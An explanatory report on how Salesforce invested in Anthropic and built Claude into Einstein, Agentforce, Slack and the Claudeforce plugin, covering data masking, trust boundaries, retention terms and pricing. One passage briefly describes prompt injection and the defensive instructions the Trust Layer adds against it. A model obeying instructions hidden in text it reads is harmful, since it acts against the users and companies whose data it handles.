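# The partnership between Salesforce and Anthropic over Claude in Salesforce products

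## The first investment and Claude's arrival in Einstein, 2023 to 2024

Salesforce is a San Francisco company that sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which keeps records of who a company's customers are, what they have bought, which deals the sales staff are working on, and which complaints are still open. Its applications for sales and service staff run on those records. Salesforce also owns Slack, the workplace messaging service. Anthropic develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, both former vice presidents at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Businessworld. Since 2023, Salesforce has held shares in Anthropic and has built Claude into more and more of its products.

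Salesforce launched Einstein, its brand for AI features, in 2016, at first for predictions, and began investing in language models in 2018, according to Salesforce's *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer*. Some of its own models do narrow jobs, such as generating code for Salesforce developers. But drafting an email or answering an annoyed customer takes a general-purpose model with a broad command of language, and such models are expensive to train and soon overtaken. Salesforce has the customer records and the rules about who may see them, which a model developer lacks. So it could rent general-purpose models from several suppliers, keep its own for specialised work, and sell the connection between the models and the records.

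### From the venture fund to Einstein 1 Studio

Salesforce invested in Anthropic before it used Claude in its products. In March 2023 Salesforce Ventures, the company's investment arm, opened a $250 million fund for generative AI start-ups, its largest fund up to then, according to Bloomberg's *Salesforce Launches $250 Million Fund for Generative AI Startups* (2023). The first four investments Salesforce (2023) named were Anthropic, Cohere, Hearth.AI and You.com. At the same time, Salesforce unveiled Einstein GPT, its new set of generative tools, which used models from Anthropic's rival OpenAI.

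Anthropic's Series C funding round followed on May 23, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C* (2023), a notice by the lead investor's law firm. Spark Capital led the $450 million round. Anthropic listed Google, Salesforce Ventures, Sound Ventures and Zoom Ventures among the other participants, and the law firm adds Menlo Ventures. Anthropic did not say how much each of them invested. Press reports that Businessworld collected valued the company at between $4.1 billion and $5 billion that spring. In June, when Salesforce doubled its fund to $500 million, it spoke of "further investments in Anthropic and Cohere", which suggests that it bought Anthropic shares twice in a few months, at the fund's launch and again in the Series C.

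The first Claude app for Slack dates from the same early period. Users could type @Claude in a channel and get an answer in the thread, or message it directly. Slack listed it as beta software for paying workspaces only. Claude could read conversations only in channels where someone had added it. Anthropic's *Claude in Slack* states that the app made mistakes in arithmetic, sometimes invented details, and could not look anything up or take any action. A salesperson could ask it to summarise an argument about a deal but not to open the deal's record. Anthropic kept data from these conversations for a limited time to see how people used the app, but did not use it to train models. Salesforce later set stricter terms for its CRM products.

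It set them through the Einstein Trust Layer, the software between Salesforce's applications and a language model. Opus Research's *Salesforce Introduces Einstein GPT Trust Layer* (2023) described it in June under its first name, with the main parts already in place: masking of personal data, a check for offensive language, and a rule that the model's provider keeps none of the data. Claude was not yet available through it. Salesforce's *Inside the Einstein Trust Layer* (2023), a technical account from October, names OpenAI as the launch partner and lists Anthropic on the roadmap.

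Salesforce's access to Claude came through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers through a single programming interface, so customers can change models without rebuilding the connection. On November 27, 2023, at Amazon's cloud conference, Salesforce (2023) announced that it would make Bedrock available through the Trust Layer, with models from Anthropic, AI21 Labs, Amazon, Cohere, Meta and Stability AI. The integration was due in 2024, and Anthropic had no special place among the six developers.

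On March 6, 2024, Salesforce launched Einstein 1 Studio, a set of tools that a company's own administrators can use to adapt Salesforce's AI features (Salesforce, 2024). They can write reusable instructions for a model in Prompt Builder and choose which model receives them in Model Builder. Model Builder's list of partners already included both Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock, and Salesforce advertised the choice as an advantage over products that tie a business to one model. To use a Bedrock model, customers had to grant the necessary permissions and then register the model in Model Builder, according to a July guide, AWS News' *Build generative AI–powered Salesforce applications with Amazon Bedrock* (2024).

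Anthropic announced the integration in a post in early September 2024. In the post, summarised by Makai (2024) in *Salesforce teams up with Anthropic to enhance Einstein capabilities with Claude*, Anthropic said that Salesforce customers could use Claude models in applications built with Einstein 1 Studio, in fields from marketing to healthcare. It also claimed, as the seller, that Claude had a near-human tone and invented fewer facts than other models. Model Builder had already listed Anthropic for six months, so the post probably did more to publicise the connection than to create it. Claude was now one of several models available, and customers had to select it to use it.

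### One request through the Trust Layer

*Follow the Prompt Journey*, part of a Salesforce training course, explains the Trust Layer by following a single request. In its example, Jessica is a human service agent at a credit card company. A customer complains in a chat that he cannot upgrade his card and asks whether he needs a minimum credit score. Each time he writes, the Service Replies feature in Jessica's software drafts an answer for her.

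The draft begins as a prompt template that Jessica never sees. A prompt template is a set of fixed instructions with blanks for data. This one identifies the client and the company the model is writing for, and instructs the model to ask about the problem without proposing its own solutions. If the model is unsure, it should promise to look into the matter.

Next the layer fills in the blanks. It takes the customer's name, address and history from the CRM records under Jessica's own permissions, so any field she isn't allowed to open stays out of the prompt. According to Salesforce, an automated workflow can also fetch a list of related tasks, and Data Cloud, Salesforce's product for pooling data from many systems, can supply recent orders. For Jessica's customer, a search of the company's help articles finds a passage about minimum credit scores. Salesforce calls this process grounding.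 Without it, the model would have no information about this customer, and its output would be guesswork.

The layer then masks personal data. According to Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking*, it finds this data by pattern, such as the number of digits in a social security number, and by field, using the security classifications in the company's Salesforce database. It replaces each item with a numbered placeholder, so "William Clark" becomes PERSON_0, and temporarily stores the pairing. The model can still write a letter using the placeholder instead of the name.

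Masking can hide harmless text and miss sensitive data. In the training course's example, the layer replaces the words "Cumulus credit card" with a credit card placeholder, although they contain no card number. Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking* describes more damaging cases. When someone asks for help downloading an Amazon app, the layer hides "Amazon" because it is a company name, so the model cannot identify the app. The layer also masks a ten-digit order number because it looks like an American telephone number. It can only mask what it recognises, so Salesforce's *Data Masking with Models API* tells developers to check that it supports their language and region and that masking is on, and to state the right locale in each request.

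Before the prompt leaves, the layer adds defensive instructions, such as telling the model not to answer where it has no data. These are meant to guard against invented answers and prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads. The defensive instructions are themselves only text in the prompt, so Salesforce is right to claim only that they decrease the likelihood of harm.

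The gateway encrypts the finished prompt and sends it to the model. In the course the model is OpenAI's, but for a company that had registered Claude, the gateway could send the same prompt to Bedrock. Providers normally keep prompts and answers for a while to watch for abuse. Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey* describes an agreement under which providers keep neither and Salesforce takes over the monitoring. The agreement also leaves providers with no stored data to train on. Salesforce makes these agreements with its own model partners, so a customer that brings its own Bedrock account would do well to check that account's terms too.

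When the answer comes back, the layer scores it for toxicity before restoring the masked names. The detector Salesforce described in 2023 combined a profanity filter with a small language model that the company's researchers had trained on 2.3 million prompts. It covered seven categories, including hate, violence and sexual content, and scored only English text. A score of 1 meant safest in 2023 but means most toxic in the later training course, which matters to anyone reading old logs. The layer sends the application both the answer and its score. Neither of Salesforce's two accounts describes the layer withholding answers that score badly, so what happens to them seems to depend on the application.

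The layer then swaps the real names back in, and Jessica reads a reply addressed to her customer by name, with a link to the help article. She can send it, edit it or ignore it. An audit trail records the prompt, the model's original answer, the scores and what she did with the draft. Since March 2024 Salesforce has stored this log in Data Cloud, where the company can search it and set alerts. "Zero retention" therefore applies only to the model's provider. A fairly complete record of the exchange remains inside Salesforce, which is useful to auditors but adds another store of sensitive text to protect.

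### Where the protection stops

The largest gap concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps instead of producing one draft. Salesforce turned masking off for Agentforce, its platform for such agents, probably in 2024, the year it launched. Salesforce says masking slowed the agents down and interfered with their planning, and that many customers reported less accurate answers with it on. In its example, an agent has to find accounts similar to a given one but can't compare them because masking replaces the account's details with placeholders. Masking stays on for single prompts and for built-in features such as Service Replies.

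Salesforce says repeatedly in its training course that the Trust Layer's masking is disabled for agents. The company has also explained why, which makes this account more credible than two others that suggest masking does apply to agents. Salesforce's *Trust Layer*, a page in the developer guide for Agentforce, lists masking among the layer's protections, and Härtfelder, in *Salesforce*, a 2026 article for the German technology site heise, describes the layer as removing personal data when an agent handles a request.

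With agents, a customer's name and address can reach the model in readable form. Access rules still limit which records the agent can open, and administrators can restrict what it does. But once the data reaches an outside provider, the main safeguard is the provider's promise not to keep it. That promise does not help a company whose regulator forbids sending such data out, so Salesforce, starting with Claude, kept the model's traffic inside its own cloud.

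The layer also doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. Grounding gives the model facts from the records, but these may be out of date or wrong, and the model can misread them. Härtfelder points out that the automated checks for invented content are probabilistic, and doubts that a chain of such checks will remain reliable as companies connect more systems to it. With Service Replies, Jessica makes the final check, but an agent that acts on its own may not have someone in that role.

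### Agentforce and the Model Context Protocol

Salesforce launched Agentforce in late 2024. Companies use it to build and run agents that plan steps, look up records and act on them. Service Replies, by contrast, only offers a person text. On September 6 Salesforce (2024) announced its own models for the platform: xGen-Sales, for sales tasks that run without supervision, and xLAM, a family of "large action models" that turn a request into actions. Salesforce was still building its own models after it brought Claude into Einstein, at least for specialised work.

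Anthropic developed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to PPC Land's *Salesforce puts 37 prebuilt sales skills inside Claude for pilot customers*. MCP is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. The owner of a system writes one MCP server, a small program that lists the available data and actions, and any assistant that follows the standard can then use them. Without MCP, each pairing of assistant and system needs its own connector. In Einstein, Claude received only what Salesforce had put into the prompt, whereas over MCP it could request the records itself.

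## The October 2025 expansion into regulated industries

On October 14, 2025, Salesforce and Anthropic announced that Claude would be a "preferred" model in Agentforce for companies in financial services, healthcare, cybersecurity and life sciences. These companies hold records that they aren't allowed to share freely. Salesforce had turned off masking for agents, so those records could reach a model in readable form. Salesforce (2025) and Anthropic published nearly identical accounts of the agreement, which combined a new technical arrangement with plans for joint products and closer links to Slack.

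Customers could run their agents on Claude through Amazon Bedrock while the data stayed in Salesforce's own part of the cloud, though at first this was open only to "select customers". The companies planned to start their joint products with finance, combining Anthropic's Claude for Financial Services with Salesforce's Agentforce Financial Services. In their example, a financial adviser asks an agent to summarise clients' portfolios, flag new rules that affect retirement plans, and keep track of clients' consent. Both companies described these products as still under development.

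Claude could already read Slack channels, messages and files through Slack's MCP server, and Slack users could ask Claude to analyse a document, search the web or fetch customer data from Salesforce. This was a considerable advance on the 2023 app, which could not look anything up. The companies also planned to bring Agentforce 360, the newest version of the agent platform, into Claude.

Salesforce was also deploying Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, across its global engineering organisation. Engineers type instructions in a text window called a terminal, and Claude Code writes and fixes code. Through the Slack connection, it could also read a specification from a channel and write documentation into a shared Slack page. Neither company said how many engineers used it or how much faster they worked. Anthropic used Slack for internal communication and Agentforce Sales for its sales team.

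### Where a prompt goes

Salesforce called Anthropic "the first LLM provider fully integrated within the Salesforce trust boundary". The trust boundary encloses the part of the cloud that Salesforce controls. Claude's traffic stays in a virtual private cloud, a network on Amazon's infrastructure closed to Amazon's other customers. Salesforce had promised this arrangement in the article that explained why it turned off masking for agents, so it seems to have meant the boundary partly as a substitute for masking.

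In June 2025, Salesforce published a privacy guide for Agentforce customers that set out the possible routes for a prompt (Salesforce, 2025). Suppose a bank's agent is answering a question about a loan, and the prompt contains the borrower's name and balance. If the agent uses OpenAI directly, the prompt goes to OpenAI, which becomes a sub-processor, a company that handles customers' data on Salesforce's behalf. The bank then relies on OpenAI's promise not to keep the prompt or train on it.

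If the agent uses Claude, Amazon receives the prompt and Anthropic does not. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. This protects the bank's data from Anthropic more strongly than a promise would, because Anthropic has no access to the data, but the bank still has to trust Amazon and Salesforce.

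OpenAI's models can also run without OpenAI receiving any data, because Microsoft hosts copies of them in its Azure cloud. According to the June guide, prompts for both these models and Claude on Amazon go to the hosting company, which signs the data processing agreement with Salesforce. Keeping data from a model's developer was therefore already possible before October. Unlike the Azure models, however, Claude ran inside Salesforce's own network. Salesforce's developer guide describes models from other partners as running in a "shared trust zone" or directly with the provider.

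| Route | Who receives the prompt | Who could store it | Contract that governs the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI directly | OpenAI | OpenAI, which has agreed not to | Salesforce's agreement with OpenAI |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft, under Salesforce's zero-retention policy | Salesforce's agreement with Microsoft |
| Claude on Bedrock, managed by Salesforce | Amazon, inside Salesforce's private network | Amazon, under the same policy | Salesforce's agreement with Amazon |
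| A model account the customer brings | The provider the customer chose | Depends on the customer's terms | The customer's own contract with the provider |

Salesforce can keep its own audit log whichever route a prompt takes.

### What this is worth to a bank or hospital

Banks find it slow and expensive to let another company handle their data. Anthropic's customers said in 2026 that doing so requires them to notify all their own customers, update contracts, and meet internal rules on how sensitive data is stored and audited, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Salesforce already runs much of its software on Amazon's servers, so a bank that has approved both companies can use Claude without also approving Anthropic.

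The obstacle for an American hospital is the business associate agreement, a contract that health-privacy law requires with outside firms that handle patient data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes an anonymous online commenter who said they used Bedrock because they already had such an agreement with AWS.

The boundary controls only where the data travels. It doesn't prevent Claude from misreading a rule about retirement plans and giving an adviser the wrong answer. If an administrator has given an agent access to too many records, the agent can show employees files they have no right to see, even if all model traffic stays inside the boundary. An agent can also send a client's details outside the boundary by emailing them to the wrong address. Under Salesforce's privacy guide, customers are responsible for what their agents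 produce.

A bank also has to check that its agents use Claude. According to the developer guide, Agentforce by default uses a mix of models that Salesforce selects, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Administrators have to choose the AWS-hosted option to run an agent's reasoning on Claude. Even then, an agent can call a custom prompt template that uses a different model. In its June list of sub-processors, Salesforce (2026) names OpenAI and Microsoft as providers of generative AI for Financial Services Cloud and Health Cloud, its products for banks and healthcare organisations. Some of a bank's AI traffic could therefore stay inside the boundary while another feature sent customer data to OpenAI.

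### What the named customers reported

The announcement named two companies that were already using Claude in Agentforce. One was RBC Wealth Management, part of a Canadian banking group, which used it to prepare its advisers for client meetings. Rohit Gupta, who heads its digital platforms for advisers, called this their most time-consuming task and said the tool had saved them "significant time", but he gave no figure.

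Salesforce's later customer story, *RBC Wealth Management increases advisor selling capacity with Agentforce*, reports 60 minutes of adviser time saved per meeting at a firm with 2,200 advisers. Salesforce credits the result to Agentforce and Data 360, the new name for Data Cloud. Much of the saving may come from having a client's records in one place, and a different model might have done as well. RBC Wealth Management has reported savings of 30 to 40 minutes or more per meeting in pilots of preparation and summary tools, without attributing them to Claude. The two figures come from different settings, so the gap between them doesn't measure what Claude adds, but they make it plausible that this kind of software saves an adviser a good part of an hour per meeting.

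The October announcement credits CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, with new "customer experiences and workflows" without describing any. In December its chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, praised the speed and security of Agentforce on AWS but gave no numbers. In *Salesforce and AWS Accelerate Agentic AI Transformation for Agentic Enterprises*, AWS executive Borno and Salesforce executive Landsman write that Toyota Motor North America planned to use Claude in Agentforce to schedule service appointments and manage loaner cars. They report no results from this plan.

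### Amodei's claim about safeguards

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the announcement that regulated industries need both frontier capabilities and "appropriate safeguards" before they can use AI in sensitive systems. "We've built Claude to deliver both," he said. This was a sales pitch, and the announcement included no evidence for it. A reasonable test of the claim came eight months later, when Anthropic released a more capable model on worse data terms.

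The model was Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. InfoQ reported that customers who wanted to use it on Bedrock had to let Amazon send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have staff review them. Anthropic had not seen customers' prompts or answers with earlier Claude models on Bedrock. One German practitioner called the change a "deal breaker". The security researcher Chris Farris argued that it removed the whole point of Bedrock, which was to be a neutral party between companies and model developers. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the rule stalled purchases by regulated companies, which understood the security argument but still couldn't use the model.

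So Amodei was right that such customers will turn down a better model if the terms are wrong. But "safeguards" covers two aims that can conflict. Customers wanted their data protected, which meant that nobody should store it, while Anthropic wanted to prevent misuse of the model. Anthropic argued that this required storing data for a while, because sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts.

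Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September 2026 after talks with more than 100 customers, including Salesforce. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and automated alerts go to their own staff rather than Anthropic's. Amazon has also changed its terms. AWS's *Data retention* states that Amazon now stores Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic itself for up to 30 days and does not share it with Anthropic. Customers eligible for the new programme get zero retention until the end of 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

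The second half of Amodei's claim, that Anthropic built Claude to deliver the safeguards, is weaker. In the October agreement, Salesforce and Amazon provided the protections that mattered most to a bank's lawyers: the private network, the hosting and the contracts. Anthropic contributed by letting others run its model where Anthropic could not see the data. Rivals can offer similar protection. In August 2026 OpenAI began testing a system meant to detect misuse across related interactions without keeping business customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

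Salesforce's November 2026 model list goes up to Claude Opus 5.5 and includes no Fable models. The retention rule would be enough reason to exclude them, because Salesforce tells customers that outside models retain none of their data.

### The agreements with OpenAI and Google

On the same day as the Anthropic announcement, Salesforce (2025) announced a partnership with OpenAI and called OpenAI's offering "a preferred model" too, so the label was not exclusive to Claude. Customers could make OpenAI's model the default for Prompt Builder and for the Atlas Reasoning Engine, the part of Agentforce that plans an agent's steps. OpenAI's models were available in Agentforce immediately, while Claude was available only to selected customers.

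The OpenAI agreement was also broader in some respects. It would let employees query Salesforce records from inside ChatGPT and merchants using Salesforce's commerce software sell to ChatGPT's users. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent and a direct competitor to Claude Code, could take on programming tasks in Slack. Salesforce was therefore promoting Codex to its customers while giving Claude Code to its own engineers.

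Two days later, Salesforce (2025) announced that Google's Gemini models could also power the Atlas Reasoning Engine. The companies were adapting Gemini for use in large action models and connecting Agentforce to Gmail and Google's other office software. Within three days, Salesforce had promoted models from three competing developers for the same purpose.

In practice, "preferred" meant something close to "supported and recommended". Claude's main distinction in October was its place inside the trust boundary, but it was not the only model family there for long. Salesforce's current list also puts Amazon's Nova models inside the boundary, while OpenAI's and Google's models remain outside.

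### Agentforce 360 for AWS

In December 2025 Salesforce and AWS packaged the October arrangement as a product called Agentforce 360 for AWS, due in early 2026. It was to run entirely on Amazon's infrastructure and keep the private network and the ban on outside storage. Claude would be available to power the reasoning engine, and customers would be able to choose between Claude and Nova models in Prompt Builder. Salesforce also promised an automatic record of every action an agent takes, which nobody can alter. A bank could use that record to show an examiner how an agent reached a bad decision.

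The larger addition was a way to buy the product, which Salesforce would sell only through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software. Large companies often commit in advance to spending a certain amount with Amazon, and Salesforce advertised the product as a way to use those commitments. A customer could pay for its agents from an approved budget, on the same bill as its other cloud services. Salesforce had good reason to expect customers to buy this way, because Borno and Landsman put its AWS Marketplace sales at more than $2 billion in under 18 months.

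## Claudeforce and the use of Salesforce from inside Claude, 2026

Through 2025, most people who used Claude with Salesforce did so inside a Salesforce product. In 2026 the two companies also made Salesforce products available inside Claude, starting with Slack in January. Subscribers to Claude's paid plans could use Slack from Claude on the web or desktop, according to Salesforce. The Letter Two's *Salesforce Brings Slack and Agentforce Into Claude* (2026) called this a good example of Salesforce opening its platform "without giving up control". In August customer records also became available in Claude, and the main dispute about the partnership became whether Salesforce could keep that control.

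### Headless 360 and the connection problem

On April 15, Salesforce (2026) launched Headless 360, a set of interfaces that let AI agents use its data and workflows without going through its screens. An agent can call a programming interface (API), use an MCP tool or run a typed command. The launch was aimed mainly at developers and included more than 60 new MCP tools and over 30 sets of ready-made instructions for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *Salesforce just put its entire CRM inside Claude* (Nuñez, 2026) dates the launch to March, but that was when Salesforce's co-founder Parker Harris asked, "Why should you ever log into Salesforce again?"

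Salesforce argued that agents still need its platform because a bare database wouldn't show them that a customer has an unresolved complaint and a contract up for renewal in 30 days, or which approvals the legal department requires. Companies have spent years recording such information in Salesforce, and Headless 360 makes it available to agents.

Patrick Stokes, Salesforce's president of applications and marketing, told Nuñez that customers rushed to connect the company's MCP servers to AI assistants and that "Claude rose to the top". But each employee had to know what an MCP server was, find the right one, connect it, and make sure it respected their permissions, which few salespeople can do. On August 19 Salesforce (2026) opened a beta of a more capable server, which lets agents in Claude, ChatGPT and other products discover a company's records, workflows and rules for themselves. This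 saved developers from describing everything in advance, but it didn't give ordinary salespeople a simple way to connect.

According to Stokes, the solution came from Anthropic. When Salesforce raised the problem, Anthropic replied that its own staff already used Salesforce almost entirely through Claude, with written instructions and MCP servers, and the companies decided to turn that set-up into a product. *Claudeforce* (2026), Salesforce's product page, credits both companies, whose salespeople had been connecting servers and writing instructions by hand, one user at a time. Both accounts come from Salesforce, and in both the product began as a workaround used by software salespeople.

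### Updating a deal from Claude

Salesforce and Anthropic announced Claudeforce, an expansion of their partnership, on August 26 (Salesforce, 2026). Its first product is Salesforce in Claude, a plugin for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work. The plugin comes with 37 skills for salespeople, each a file of instructions for one kind of task, such as preparing for a call or reviewing all the deals in progress.

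Suppose a seller learns on the phone that a customer will sign a month late, and asks Claude to update the deal. Claude first looks through its skills for instructions that fit. The product page shows two that might apply, "log-activity" and "close-plan". Claude reads the matching file, then calls Salesforce's MCP server to fetch the deal's record.

The server works under the seller's existing permissions. If the seller can't see a record, Stokes said, the server can't access it either, so Claude can't read or change it. Claude drafts updates to Salesforce, which take effect only after the seller approves them, according to Anthropic's *Salesforce in Claude*.

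The change goes through Salesforce, where the company's business rules apply. If the company requires a manager to approve large discounts, for example, a discount entered through Claude should need the same approval as one entered directly in Salesforce. This protection is stronger than the defensive instructions that the Trust Layer adds to a prompt, because ordinary software outside the model enforces the permissions and business rules.

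Neither control catches an incorrect update that the seller has permission to make. If Claude misreads the call notes and enters March instead of April on the seller's own deal, Salesforce will probably accept it. The remaining check is the seller's approval, which will be weak if the seller has forty updates to approve at once.

An administrator connects the plugin once for the whole sales team and manages sign-in and permissions centrally. During each seller's introduction, Claude reads their Salesforce and Slack data, and any other sources they have connected, and builds a dashboard of their accounts and deals. Apex Hours' *Claudeforce Explained* (2026), a guide for Salesforce administrators, estimates that anyone who has set up one of Salesforce's hosted MCP servers will recognise about 70% of the underlying technology. The new parts are therefore mostly the skills and the simple set-up.

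Salesforce also promises that companies won't have to re-audit each account. That is reasonable for permissions, since the plugin creates no new ones, but a security team still has to check where the data goes. When Claude runs inside the Salesforce trust boundary, Anthropic never receives the prompt. With Salesforce in Claude, the customer contracts with Anthropic for the model, so the records Claude reads appear to go to Anthropic. The product page lists zero data retention for the Sonnet, Opus and Haiku models but doesn't mention the more powerful Fable and Mythos. A bank that chose Claude on Bedrock to keep its records away from Anthropic would need to review the plugin separately.

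It would also receive two bills. Anthropic charges for Claude's work, and Salesforce charges for the calls Claude makes to its platform, with an allowance that depends on the customer's Salesforce edition. "You can't buy this on one piece of paper at the moment," Stokes said. A single request can add to both bills, which makes the cost of a routine update hard to predict.

### Available, preferred and default

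The August agreement also covered Claude's place inside Salesforce's own products. The announcement uses the words "available", "default" and "preferred". "Available" means that a customer can choose Claude, "default" means that the product uses Claude unless someone changes the setting, and "preferred" is a recommendation, as it was in October 2025.

| Product | What it is for | Claude's position |
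|---|---|---|
| Slack AI and Slackbot | Slack's AI features and its built-in assistant | Default |
| Agentforce Coworker | An assistant that works across Salesforce, Slack, Gmail and other applications | Default |
| Agentforce Vibes | Writing code for Salesforce applications | Default |
| Headless 360 | Access for outside agents | Default, in one of the announcement's lists |
| Atlas Reasoning Engine | Planning the steps of a customer's agents | Available, as one reasoning model |
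| Agent Builder | Building those agents | Available |
| Claude Code | Programming by Salesforce's own engineers | Default |
| Claude Code and Claude Enterprise | Work by Salesforce's own developers and office staff | Preferred |

Claude's position was therefore weakest in the part of Agentforce that runs customers' own agents. Apex Hours lists Atlas, Vibes, Coworker and Agent Builder together as places where Claude is available, which obscures this difference.

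The announcement partly causes such confusion. It describes Claude as the default in Vibes in one passage but omits Vibes from a later list of defaults. That list includes Headless 360, which lets any company's agent reach Salesforce, but the announcement doesn't explain what a default model would do there. PPC Land complained of "an unusual amount of ambiguity about who can actually use it". The announcement gives release dates only for the plugin and its later skills.

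A default also allows for competing models. When Salesforce described Vibes in April, customers could use either Claude Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-5. Still, many customers will never change the setting, so becoming Slack's default model probably brought Claude more users than any earlier step in the partnership.

Slack also gained two newer ways to work with Claude, called Claude Tag and Slack Code. Team members can mention Claude Tag in a thread to have it carry out shared tasks, and it retains context from the channel's discussions. Slack Code provides channels where programmers and AI agents write and review software together. Claude was a founding partner for Slack Code, but this does not exclude other companies' agents.

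### The beta and Dreamforce

Anthropic released Salesforce in Claude as a beta on September 15, as planned. On the same day, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, gave the keynote at Dreamforce, the company's annual conference. A week later, *5 Biggest Channel Takeaways From Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) reported the investment bank TD Cowen's figures of 40 customers in the private pilot and up to 1,000 in the open beta.

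In its account of the August announcement, IT Brief New Zealand reported that more skills would start to arrive in the third quarter of 2026. Nuñez gave the same date and said the skills would serve other business functions. Salesforce's announcement now gives late 2026, so the schedule seems to have slipped by a few months.

The main product at Dreamforce was AIforce, which Salesforce (2026) unveiled the same day. Salesforce had already said that AIforce made the Claude plugin possible, calling it a "harness" that brings a company's data and workflows to any agent. That description would have fit Headless 360 equally well. In August, Constellation Research's *Salesforce aims to be your enterprise AI harness, touts AIforce* (2026) found the details sparse. Benioff had told investors that AIforce was a "user interface harness that sits on top of our core systems".

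According to reports from the conference, Headless 360 lets an agent reach the data, while AIforce also helps it present the results on a screen made for the request. A sales manager could ask Claude or Slack which deals are in trouble and get a screen where they can update records and start workflows. In SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce after Dreamforce* (2026), the analysts Dave Vellante and George Gilbert argue that this is the real change, because people have always started with an application's screen and can now start with the result they want.

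AIforce is open to other companies' assistants too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei spoke during Benioff's keynote, but Benioff later shared a stage with OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said it "would be great" to bring Salesforce's interfaces to ChatGPT eventually. Agents running in ChatGPT could already connect to Headless 360's server. Anthropic had a ready-made sales product and the name Claudeforce, but it did not have exclusive access to Salesforce's data.

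### Who keeps the customer

Salesforce has traditionally charged for each employee who uses its software. If salespeople work in Claude all day, their employer may wonder why it also pays for Salesforce seats. It may also come to see Claude as the product and Salesforce as a replaceable database behind it. Investors call the wider version of this fear the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), the industry's name for programs that companies rent online.

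"That's not what we're seeing at all," Stokes told Nuñez. He thinks customers value the data and the years of business practice recorded in Salesforce, and that the screens were only a way to reach them. To decide in the morning which deals to work on, he said, a seller once had to open each record, read its history and make a plan, which took "like 10,000 clicks". Claude does this in about 30 seconds. "I'm actually using Salesforce more than I ever would have before," he said, because he no longer has to do all that clicking.

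Benioff made a similar case at Dreamforce. According to Millward (2026), in *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026*, Benioff and other data companies argue that AI tools are nothing without the data in their platforms. Benioff called the change "an interface revolution", comparable to the moves from typed commands to windows, then to the web and phones. TechRadar's *Salesforce reveals 'Claudeforce' in major new Anthropic AI deal* reports that he rejects the idea of a SaaSpocalypse altogether.

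Stokes's answer shows that Salesforce may do more work when people use Claude, but that doesn't mean it will keep those customers. Whether it does depends on how hard it would be for them to move their records and rules elsewhere, or to manage without them.

Morgan Stanley's analysts doubt that this protection will last. According to Millward, they think Salesforce risks becoming a lower-value supplier in the background, and that usage charges may not make up for lost seats. They also think better ways of giving AI models context could erode the advantage Salesforce gets from its metadata, the descriptions of how a company's records and processes fit together. If a model can work out from emails and contracts which deals need a lawyer's approval, the rule stored in Salesforce is worth less. KeyBanc's analysts approved of Salesforce following its customers' preferences, but asked whether Salesforce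 or Anthropic would make more money from Claudeforce.

TD Cowen was more hopeful, arguing that AI interfaces give people new ways to use data shut away in business software. Morgan Stanley itself thought the more flexible products could encourage existing customers to expand and upgrade. Vellante and Gilbert thought customers may well do more on Salesforce's platform, but that once they work somewhere else, their next purchase "may not automatically stay within Salesforce".

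The best independent evidence for Stokes's view comes from the research firm Qualitate, whose findings SiliconANGLE reports. Among customers who had modelled or already felt the financial effect of using Salesforce without its screens, 75% expected to spend more on Salesforce. This is evidence against an immediate collapse in revenue, but it is largely a forecast, and some customers may simply expect higher prices. Qualitate also found that most of the organisations it interviewed were still only testing Agentforce. Salesforce's partners told Morgan Stanley that the percentage of customers using it at scale was still in the high single digits.

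Salesforce's own figures are less useful here. The company credits Slackbot, which runs on Claude, with productivity gains among its employees equivalent to 8.1 million hours a year. Salesforce doesn't explain in the announcement how it measured those gains, and the employees work in Slack, which it owns. In August Salesforce also cited the travel company Engine, which had launched a customer service agent in 12 days, as proof that Headless 360 was working. In April it had quoted Engine's chief executive crediting Agentforce for the same 12-day launch. Neither figure concerns sellers who have moved to Claude, and the August announcement gives no results from the plugin's pilot customers.

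The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported that Salesforce planned to make companies register the outside AI agents they use, possibly as soon as the following month, as a step towards charging for them. Salesforce still controls access to the records, so it can charge for that access whichever app employees work in. This supports Stokes and Benioff, at least for now. But a high charge would also give customers a reason to move their data or limit what Claude does with it.

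The bill is hard to estimate because agents can make far more requests than people. The analyst Dion Hinchcliffe, quoted by longform.social, worries less about the price of one call than about agents that make tens of thousands of them around the clock. Redress Compliance, a software licensing consultancy, puts an ordinary Agentforce action at 20 credits, or about ten cents. But it found no published rate for reading records, changing them or starting processes, which outside agents will do most. If reading a record also cost ten cents, a seller who reviewed 200 deals each morning would spend $20 a day on that review alone. Salesforce may well charge far less. Redress Compliance expects the missing rates around January 2027, when Salesforce's financial year ends and renewals peak, and warns that customers who sign before then are accepting multi-year contracts without knowing the price.

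## What each company gains as investor, customer and supplier

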